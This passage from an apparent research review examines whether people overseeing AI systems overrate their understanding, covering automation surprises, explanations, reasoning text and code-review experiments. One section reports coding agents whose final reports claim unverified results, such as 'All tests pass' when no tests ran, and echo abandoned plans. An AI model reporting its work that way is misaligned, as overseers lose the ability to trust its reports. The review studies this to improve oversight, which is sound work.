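When *α* = 1, a person uses the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but when *α* = 99, they need to be 99% sure it is right. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest score of the group at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

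The reversal is real but slight, since the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392. All the scores were low, which is more worrying. When *α* is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 means they gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

These numbers can't be applied to today's agents, because all eight models are obsolete and people saw only one answer before each judgement. The study also didn't ask participants how well they understood the models. But it does show that a person can have definite and mistaken expectations of a machine without claiming to know how it works. For example, an overseer who says "I have no idea what goes on inside it" may still be sure that an agent that fixed one bug will fix a similar one.

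### Guessing whether a machine will succeed

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, asked people to judge their own predictions. They had 119 students play a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. Twenty landings were by a trained AI and 20 by a skilled human with the same success rate. The human tended to steady the ship above the target and then come down, whereas the AI often landed outside the flags and slid the ship along the ground towards them.

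The students guessed about two-thirds of the human's landings correctly, but just under 60% of the AI's. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right, with a small payment for accuracy. On average, they thought they had done equally well on both, which was close to the truth for the AI but a slight underestimate for the human.

This counts against a general tendency to overestimate one's understanding of machines. It is stronger evidence than the ratings of judges and radiologists because the students' estimates and scores were in the same units. But the students didn't notice that the AI was harder to predict. Being better at the game also led them to give higher estimates, though their guesses were no better. For every 10 percentage points added to a student's landing rate, her estimate of her correct guesses rose by about two points.

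This result is also less reassuring than it seems because 60% of the landings succeeded, so a student who ignored the recordings and always guessed "success" would have predicted the AI's landings at least as well as the students did. The students knew roughly how often they were right, but watching the AI had given them little or no advantage over that simple rule. Similarly, someone overseeing an agent that succeeds nine times in ten could always predict success, correctly say that she predicts 90% of its outcomes, and still miss every failure.

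### Pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots have more reason than students playing an unfamiliar game to think they understand the machine in front of them, because they have training, thousands of hours of practice and a professional duty to know their equipment. A flight management system, a computer that follows a route and targets entered by the crew, controls much of a modern flight. It can switch between its many modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or flies too fast or too slowly.

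Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. They asked the pilots for examples of when the system had surprised them. In one example, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew didn't change the cruising altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft kept flying level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots worked out why and started down, they had fallen behind the planned path, and the computer descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to it.

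Many of these pilots knew that they had gaps in their knowledge. Forty-five per cent agreed that there were still modes and features of the system that they did not understand. Among those with more than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed with that statement. The more experienced pilots may have learned more, or they may have stopped noticing what they didn't know. The questionnaire didn't test the pilots' knowledge, so it can't show which explanation is right. Pilots with a surprise to report may also have been more eager to reply.

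Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during simulator training. Some pilots could describe what the automatic throttles do in a normal take-off but had trouble applying this knowledge to an aborted one. They had learned what Sarter and Woods call "recipes", which worked until conditions changed. Pilots could also avoid modes they found confusing and rely on a few familiar ones, so they had few chances to discover what they had misunderstood. Sarter and Woods suggest that people can then overestimate their knowledge, especially when a device gives weak feedback about what it is doing. This mechanism is plausible and would apply to an overseer who always gives an agent the same few kinds of task, but Sarter and Woods did not measure it.

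Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, come closer to comparing claimed knowledge with tested knowledge. They asked airline pilots how much they knew about aircraft automation, and only 4.6% answered "small" or "very small". They then asked each pilot to explain three of five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly while working properly. They received 178 questionnaires that were complete enough to use.

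The success rate depended heavily on the event. In the event that was easiest to explain, an aircraft turned towards the radio beam that guides it to the runway, flew through the beam and had to come back from the other side. Of the pilots who saw this event, 83.1% gave only acceptable explanations. The share was 49.4% when the aircraft didn't respond to a new altitude and 48.3% when it didn't turn after take-off. It fell to 29.2% when the aircraft failed to join the approach to a new runway and to 21.3% when it missed the altitude limits on its descent.

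Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the beam if she approached it too fast and at too sharp an angle. The missed altitude limits depended on calculations inside the computer that have no counterpart in flying by hand. This pattern fits the projection account quite well. Imagining oneself in the machine's place gives the right answer when the machine faces the same problem a person would, but it doesn't help when the cause lies in how the computer stores and uses data.

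A pilot who says she knows a "moderate" amount about automation has not claimed that she can explain a missed altitude limit, so comparing the 4.6% with the 21.3% does not show that pilots greatly overestimate themselves. Some of the events also may not have applied to her aircraft, and Mauro and colleagues scored blank answers as wrong. Pilots who found the system more predictable gave better explanations, so their impressions of it were somewhat informative. Flying experience was unrelated to performance.

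### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and other operators often measure situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Sarter and Woods quote a remark that the three questions pilots ask most often about an automated cockpit are "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These questions correspond closely to the three parts of situation awareness.

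Researchers measure an operator's awareness of a situation in two main ways. In one, they stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what is happening. They might ask a pilot which mode is active and what the aircraft will do when it reaches its target altitude, then check her answers against the simulator's records. In the other, the operator rates her own awareness, usually after the exercise. The first method tests understanding and the second measures perceived understanding, but both concern a particular moment rather than the machine in general. A pilot might understand the automation very well and still not know which mode it is in.

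Stopping the simulation interrupts the work, so some researchers question operators while they work. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compares how sensitive the two approaches are and how well they predict performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that her synthesis selected earlier results by statistical significance, which makes the link between awareness and performance look stronger than it is. So even though a test of awareness has right and wrong answers, it is an imperfect guide to how well someone will do the job.

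Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, also compared tested awareness with self-ratings across earlier studies. A divergence between the two is a reason not to use self-ratings in place of a test, but it doesn't by itself show that operators overestimate themselves. Self-ratings would also diverge from test scores if half the operators were too confident and half too modest. The scales differ too, so a rating of five out of seven can't be subtracted from a score of 14 out of 20. To find overestimation, researchers would have to ask operators how many questions they think they answered correctly, as Kandul and colleagues did with their students.

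### Checking the rules for a robot

The people in all these studies had to judge a machine whose workings they could not fully see. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people who had all the information they needed. They showed 62 adults a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a formal specification, which is a precise set of rules that the blue team's robots had to obey. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game for blue.

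This is harder than it sounds because a specification is invalid if even one plan that obeys it could lose. For example, if the rules require a blue robot to reach the flag and bring it home but don't keep it away from a red player, many plans that obey them will win, but some will lose. A specification is also invalid if no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases as valid, invalid because blue could lose, or invalid because no plan was possible, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They earned more money for more correct answers.

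On average, participants got 45% right. That is better than the 33% expected from random guessing, but worse than the 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid. Participants were biased towards answering "valid". They usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An overseer could make the same mistake by approving an agent's plan after thinking of one way it would work.

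Participants were barely more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, with a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications, were very confident, and their confidence did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. With only 13 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Familiarity was associated with somewhat better scores, but those scores varied a lot.

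Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, English text or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Researchers may also have misjudged how easily people understand such specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers claiming that they are easy to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

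The experiment showed most clearly that participants could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Several said afterwards that the task had been harder than they expected. An overseer who felt that way might be more careful in general, but she still wouldn't know which of her approvals to reconsider. The experiment can't show by how many percentage points participants overestimated themselves, because they rated their confidence in words, from "very unconfident" to "very confident".

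## Do explanations, reasoning text and summaries create false understanding?

People who feel they don't understand an algorithm tend to want an explanation. AI agents produce a lot of explanatory text without anyone asking, including reasoning, comments on each step and a final report. Reading this text could raise an overseer's tested understanding, her perceived understanding, or both. It creates false understanding when it raises her perceived understanding more than her tested understanding.

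An explanation can also give good reasons why an answer is right without describing how anyone reached it. A maths teacher can explain why a pupil's answer is correct without knowing whether the pupil worked it out, guessed or copied it. Someone who reads a good argument for an AI system's answer may wrongly believe she knows how the system reached it.

### Explaining a loan decision

Before chatbots became common, researchers mostly studied explanations of single predictions. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, to imagine lending money through a website. A machine-learning model used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk of a missed payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so nobody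 could follow its workings directly.

The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction fairly among the seven facts that contributed to it. The expected risk across all borrowers was 32%, and each fact moved a borrower's predicted risk up or down from there. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. A spreadsheet showed 16 borrowers at a time, with facts that raised the risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. Participants could also invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

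Each explanation covered only one borrower, so participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. This was hard because the facts interacted, and the same fact could matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another.

Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. The online group first saw some predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 meant they also understood the effect of each value and how the facts interacted. The average ratings were as follows.

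| After this stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings by 0.42 points. On the eight-question test, participants with a moderator got 2.85 questions right on average and those online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After people saw these results, their ratings fell about a point from where they had been after exploring the explanations.

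Writing an explanation reliably lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent more time on it. People in the online group stayed confident until they saw their results. Even those who got five questions right tended to lower their ratings, which suggests they had expected to do better.

This is better evidence of overestimation than a fall in ratings after writing about zippers, because participants had just seen their results on a test with known answers. But Chromik and colleagues didn't ask participants how many questions they thought they had got right, so the size of the error is unclear. The test may also have required more knowledge than participants had claimed. Someone who rates her understanding 4 because she knows credit history matters most may not be able to predict whether the model will put a borrower's risk at 15% or 30%. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations,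 so the study can't show how much the explanations improved test scores.

Six participants who thought aloud as they worked tended to remember striking cases as if they were general rules, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and to overlook other facts that mattered, such as gender. The explanations they saw did add up to the model's actual predictions, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) points out that when an explanation is incorrect, people can form a coherent picture of the wrong feature.

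### A system that could not see colour

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a specific limitation of an AI system. They used systems that answer questions about pictures, and sometimes secretly gave them greyscale copies. They selected questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. One question asked what season a picture of grass and trees showed. The system answered summer when given the colour version, but autumn when given the greyscale version, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it could only guess that the trees were green.

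The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour. Half saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw the explanations. The explanations led participants to rate the systems higher, although Sieker and colleagues had expected the explanations to expose the problem. When the systems had received greyscale pictures, participants who saw only answers rated the systems' ability to recognise colours between 1.69 and 1.84 out of 5 on average, depending on the system and the set of pictures. Participants who also saw explanations rated it between 1.93 and 2.36 on average, and they rated every other ability higher too.

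Some of those other increases may be justified, because an explanation that correctly mentions a metal cylinder is evidence that the system can recognise shapes and materials, even if its answer is wrong. But nothing could justify a higher rating for recognising colours in a greyscale picture. The ratings stayed low, so the explanations made people more lenient about a system they could see was failing, without convincing them that it worked. Sieker and colleagues asked about the systems' abilities and not about participants' own understanding, so their results show that participants' mental models became less accurate, but not that participants overestimated how well they understood the systems.

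*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak) found that merely expecting an explanation can make people feel that they understand how an algorithm works. This fits Sloman and Rabb's finding that people count knowledge as their own when they think they could access it. If this effect carries over to agents, an "explain" button could make overseers feel that they understand an agent even if they never press it.

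### Learning from a chatbot

The way people receive an explanation also seems to matter. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) gave 102 university students four questions like those in the original experiments, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised chatbot the questions, and it returned explanations the researchers had written in advance with ChatGPT. A second group read the same explanations on screen without knowing their source, and a third group read nothing. All the students predicted how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it.

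Ratings fell most among the students who used the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they fell 0.54 points further than among students who read the same texts directly, and 0.90 points further than among students who read nothing. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that coders judged the chatbot group's written explanations less accurate than those of students who had read the texts directly.

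The texts were identical, so their quality can't explain the difference. Perhaps students read less carefully when they feel they could ask again, but the experiment didn't test this. The larger fall could reflect higher predictions, harsher ratings afterwards, or both. Either way, the students in the chatbot group didn't foresee how poor their explanations would be. The coders' scores make this more convincing than two self-ratings alone, although each group had only about 34 students.

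The experiment was about students' understanding of zippers, not of the chatbot. An overseer who asks an agent to explain code it has written is in a similar position. She may come away believing she could explain the code to a colleague, and find out she can't only when she tries.

#### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how explanations affect people's confidence in a model's answers. The 301 participants saw multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with an answer and explanation from one of three now-obsolete language models, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

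Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers, which participants never saw, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached participants.

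In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, so the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

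Participants were also no more accurate than the models when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Those who saw answers from GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. In 82% of all cases, people gave the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in the models' answers, not perceived understanding. But someone approving an agent's work also has to judge whether the result is right. If longer explanations affect overseers similarly, a more detailed report could make them more confident in that judgement without making it more accurate.

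### Following a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. An overseer who reads these steps will naturally infer which ones led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether such inferences are correct.

They needed a way to establish which sentences had really influenced a later one, so they removed earlier sentences one at a time and let the model continue. Let *q* be the original question, *S* the reasoning so far, and *M*(*q*, *S*) the next sentence the model writes. An earlier sentence *c* influences that next sentence if

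*M*(*q*, *S*) ≠ *M*(*q*, *S* without *c*),

where ≠ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers made the models choose the most likely continuation every time, so that a change could not be due to chance. Another language model then scored how similar the original and new sentences were. Levy and colleagues counted only very low scores as a change and very high scores as no change, and ignored everything in between.

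They applied this test to the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school maths problems, and used the results to make 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a highlighted target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose the only one of the four that influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence.

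#### The sprint problem

In one published example, the model has to work out how many metres James runs a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are a remark that James is doing sprints, a restatement of the problem that includes the 60 metres, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and "First, let's understand the components here."

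The correct answer is the remark about breaking the problem down. Without it, the model begins "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint. The hint shows this, but it is hard to see how a reader could use it to identify the right sentence. The restatement looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target sentence, but removing it changes nothing important, presumably because the original problem also gives the number.

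The 80 participants, all with university degrees, chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. People did no better if they took longer over a question, used AI more often or were already familiar with reasoning text. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

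Readers seem to look for earlier sentences with content related to the target sentence, and they choose correctly when those sentences are also the influential ones. In a problem about dance classes, most people correctly said that "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16." In a problem about house prices, the target was a remark that a 100% increase is a doubling. Most people chose an earlier sentence that made the same point, but the influential sentence was the one that introduced a 150% increase. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance, so participants' ideas about what mattered misled them.

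#### Did the participants overestimate themselves?

People who score 29% may have expected to score 29%, so low accuracy alone doesn't show overestimation. Levy and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how well they expected to do. They report that these ratings had no reliable relation to the scores, but not how high the ratings were, so the study can't show whether participants were overconfident.

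Even the lack of a relation between participants' expectations and their scores is weak evidence that people lack insight into their own ability. If every participant had a 29% chance of answering each of the 50 questions correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, so there was little real difference in skill for the expectations to predict.

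The removal test also probably does not capture what an overseer needs to know. It measures influence on the next sentence, and a change there may not affect the final answer. It can also miss information that the model needs if that information appears in two places. A reader who says that the model got the 60 metres from James's problem is right about the source, even if the restatement fails the test. Levy and colleagues think readers must recognise these influences for the text to explain the model's process. But an overseer can notice that an agent has misread her request or relied on a false assumption without knowing which sentence prompted which.

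The test matters more to an overseer who wants to know what would have made the agent act differently. She might read that an agent checked a file before deleting it and conclude that it deletes files only after checking. The results give her good reason to doubt such inferences until she has changed the situation and seen what the agent does. They therefore weaken claims about explaining an agent more than they weaken claims about recognising its mistakes.

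#### The most satisfying explanation

A later experiment comes closer to measuring whether people feel they understand a model's process. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished secondary school to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry exam questions were correct. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. The leading AI companies generally show users something closer to a summary than to the full reasoning.

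Participants who saw any of this extra text said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had helped for 83.0% of the arguments in favour of the answer but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. The arguments could show why an answer might be right, but they contained no record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it.

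This is the clearest sign in these studies that fluent text can make people think they understand a process better than they do. But the groups were small, and some participants may have meant only that the argument was easier to follow. The full reasoning is also an imperfect standard, because a model's written steps don't always reflect how it reached its answer. Some models released in 2026 also solve more problems without any visible reasoning.

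### What an agent's report leaves out

An agent that works for an hour produces far more text than a model answering an exam question, and many overseers read little beyond its final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their stated plans and with logs of what they did. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The sessions contained 355,942 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

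On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions in its session. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. An omission isn't an error, and a report that listed every action would be as long as the log, but a reader can't recover much of the missing detail. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, without adding others that an agent would plausibly have taken. Its list scored about 0.2 against the log, where 1 is a perfect match. An experienced developer might do better because she would probably fill in some of the missing actions correctly, though she might also fill in some that never happened.

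The reports of sessions that later needed human correction were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than those of other sessions. An overseer therefore can't rely on an incomplete report as a warning that something went wrong.

#### Reports that match the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In sessions where an agent stated a plan, it dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. To test whether reports hide these departures, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the share of a report's actions that appear in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log.

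Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes two edits and stops, but its report mentions reading, editing and testing. All three reported actions are in the plan, and two of the three are in the log, so the difference is

3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened. Across 2,327 sessions, the median was zero and the number was positive in 38.7%, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the number tended to be higher the further an agent had departed from its plan (correlation 0.55).

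Part of this correlation comes from how the number is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the number can't be positive. The more planned steps the agent drops, the higher the number can be. The correlation of 0.55 therefore exaggerates the drift towards the plan. But the calculation alone doesn't make reports resemble abandoned plans, and most reports did resemble them in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan.

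This is a problem for overseers who check the agent's report against its plan, as several of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues might. When the agent has abandoned its plan, the report is likely to match the plan better than either matches the work, so the comparison will tend to reassure the overseer when she most needs to read the log.

#### Claims without evidence

Some claims in the reports had no support in the log. In one session the report said "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported opening a request to merge its changes, but it had only inspected a run of automated checks and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that such reports often describe an end state the agent never verified.

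Their data don't give a reliable rate for these claims. A language model classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but when the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had accepted far too many unsupported claims, so the true rate is probably higher. Yang and colleagues' figure for unfaithful work reports is more useful, though it counts reports rather than claims.

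This study shows how little information most reports contain for overseers. An overseer who treats a report as a fairly complete account of the work is probably overestimating how much she knows about it. But the study included no human readers, so it can't show that overseers overrate what they learn from a report.

### When explanations do help

Explanations can also make people's judgements more accurate. Palod and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared how often people accepted correct and wrong answers.

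| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Summaries had the same effect to a smaller extent, according to Palod and colleagues' own figures, although they say no other format did both. Full reasoning made people much more likely to accept correct answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the paper's conclusion that it is persuasive without being informative seems too harsh. The group that saw full reasoning made the right judgement 60.4% of the time, the same as the group that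 saw both sides. Only the one-sided argument clearly made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers.

These differences are uncertain because each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap between two groups could easily arise by chance. If the advantage of two-sided arguments is real, it probably comes from giving the reader a specific objection to consider, which is hard to invent for someone who couldn't solve the problem.

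How much explanations helped also depended on what people already knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, and between 56.7% and 58.9% with two-sided arguments, a summary or the full reasoning. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% correctly with no explanation, and none of the formats reliably improved on that.

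Another promising approach, from Steyvers and colleagues, is to match a model's wording to its internal confidence. The answer begins with "I am not sure" when the model assigns it a low probability, and with "I am sure" when the probability is high. They simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the wording a participant saw happened to match the model's confidence. In these, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to improve on the answers they doubted. An overseer may be better off, since she can withhold approval or ask someone else.

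*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) draws on four decades of research to recommend explanations that use contrasts, in which one thing changes and the user sees whether the outcome changes too. It also recommends letting users explain the system to themselves and see where it fails as well as where it works. An overseer could give an agent the same task twice, with one instruction changed, and predict the difference before looking at the results.

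The timing of explanations may also matter. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated medical diagnosis system, in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. By analogy, an overseer may gain more from a short explanation of why an agent just abandoned its plan than from commentary on every step. None of these experiments involved people reviewing an agent's work. In such reviews, the way a trace is displayed and the comments in the code may also affect what people notice.

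## What happens when people who supervise AI agents are tested?

Three experiments from 2026 gave people work produced by an AI system, some of it faulty, and recorded whether they spotted the faults and how sure they were. In two of them, the system was an agent. People were often about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. However, they rated their confidence in a piece of work, which is different from how well they thought they understood the agent. A survey from the same year asked practitioners how well they understood their agents but did not test them.

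### Faults that pass the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks. For each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, such as one that adds up each member's charges. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on invented data or question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it to pass automatic checks. The researchers told everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality.

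The researchers also controlled the code the agent first produced. In two tasks it was correct, and in two others it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final solution met every requirement.

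Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) and handed over faulty code in the other 43. They had rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of those failures. Confidence did not vary greatly from task to task, although success did.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
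| List who attended each class | Drops people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

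On the class-times task, 11 of 12 people were wrong, yet the average confidence was 4.08. This strongly suggests overestimation, however people interpreted the confidence scale. It fits Moore and Healy's finding that people overestimate themselves most on hard tasks.

The figure of 34 out of 43 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts only the failures. Suppose a programmer gives every task a 4, and means by it that she is about 80% sure. All her failures will then come with a confident rating, even if she is right 80% of the time. Something like this may have happened here. If participants handed over correct code in every task without a silent defect, their success rate across all the tasks with usable results was

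(72 + 71 + 28) / 214 = 80%.

That is an upper limit, since some people may have failed the other tasks too. But it means that a rating of 4 on every task could have been a fair estimate for the whole session. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the silent defect than when they had not, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round of three tasks and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. An overseer could not use differences that small to decide which approvals to recheck.

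### Accepting what looks right

In a second experiment, half of the material was wrong, so a high overall success rate can't justify the participants' confidence. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, for example that a list is in order. If that statement is false when the program runs, the program reports an error. Some researchers hope that people will be able to review a few assertions instead of all the code an AI system writes, which only works if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

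Each participant saw ten functions, each paired with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Overall, they were right about 61% of the time. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

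One function returned the items that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the incorrect assertion gave the expected output as two 1s. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion for this function, 92% accepted it, while 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

Participants who rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Siu and colleagues similarly suspected that people in their capture-the-flag experiment stopped looking once they had found one plan that worked. An assertion that is right in ordinary cases gives readers a reason to stop checking early.

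The participants judged single functions, with no agent involved, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are out of date. The models' age matters less than usual because the experiment tested readers. But current models may make rarer and subtler mistakes, and nobody has shown whether people would do better or worse with those. The word "overconfident" in the title is reasonable, but a rating scale can't show how overconfident the participants were in percentage points.

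### Where the checking breaks down

Most participants in the coding study did check the agent's work, so they don't seem to have been careless. Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks and counted how many reached each stage of a successful check. The refund task shows what each stage involves.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What it could mean in the refund task |
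|---|---|---|
| Passed the required checks | 71 | The function runs and gives plausible totals |
| Checked something more | 65 | Running the supplied example again |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | Trying a cancelled charge |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | Trying a charge and an equal refund |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | Noticing that the total is not zero |
| Fixed it | 26 | Subtracting the refund and testing again |

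Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages, which brings the total to 28.

A cancelled charge is a sensible test, but the faulty code handles cancellations correctly. Only a refund exposes the problem. A member who pays 50 and gets 50 back should owe nothing, but the agent's function reports 50. This task was the easiest of the six, so it is a better example of the stages than of how difficult the tasks were.

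In about two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43), the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In six of these, the participant relied on the required checks alone, and in the other 23 they did something more but kept it general, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its code. In five other failures, participants tested a real risk, but the wrong one. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

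A general check is misleading because it nearly always finds no problems. The participant has made an effort, so finding nothing feels like evidence that the work is correct. One participant said afterwards that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

People who check an agent's reasoning instead of its code can be similarly reassured. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser and shows a trace of steps and screenshots. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and were somewhat familiar with agents.

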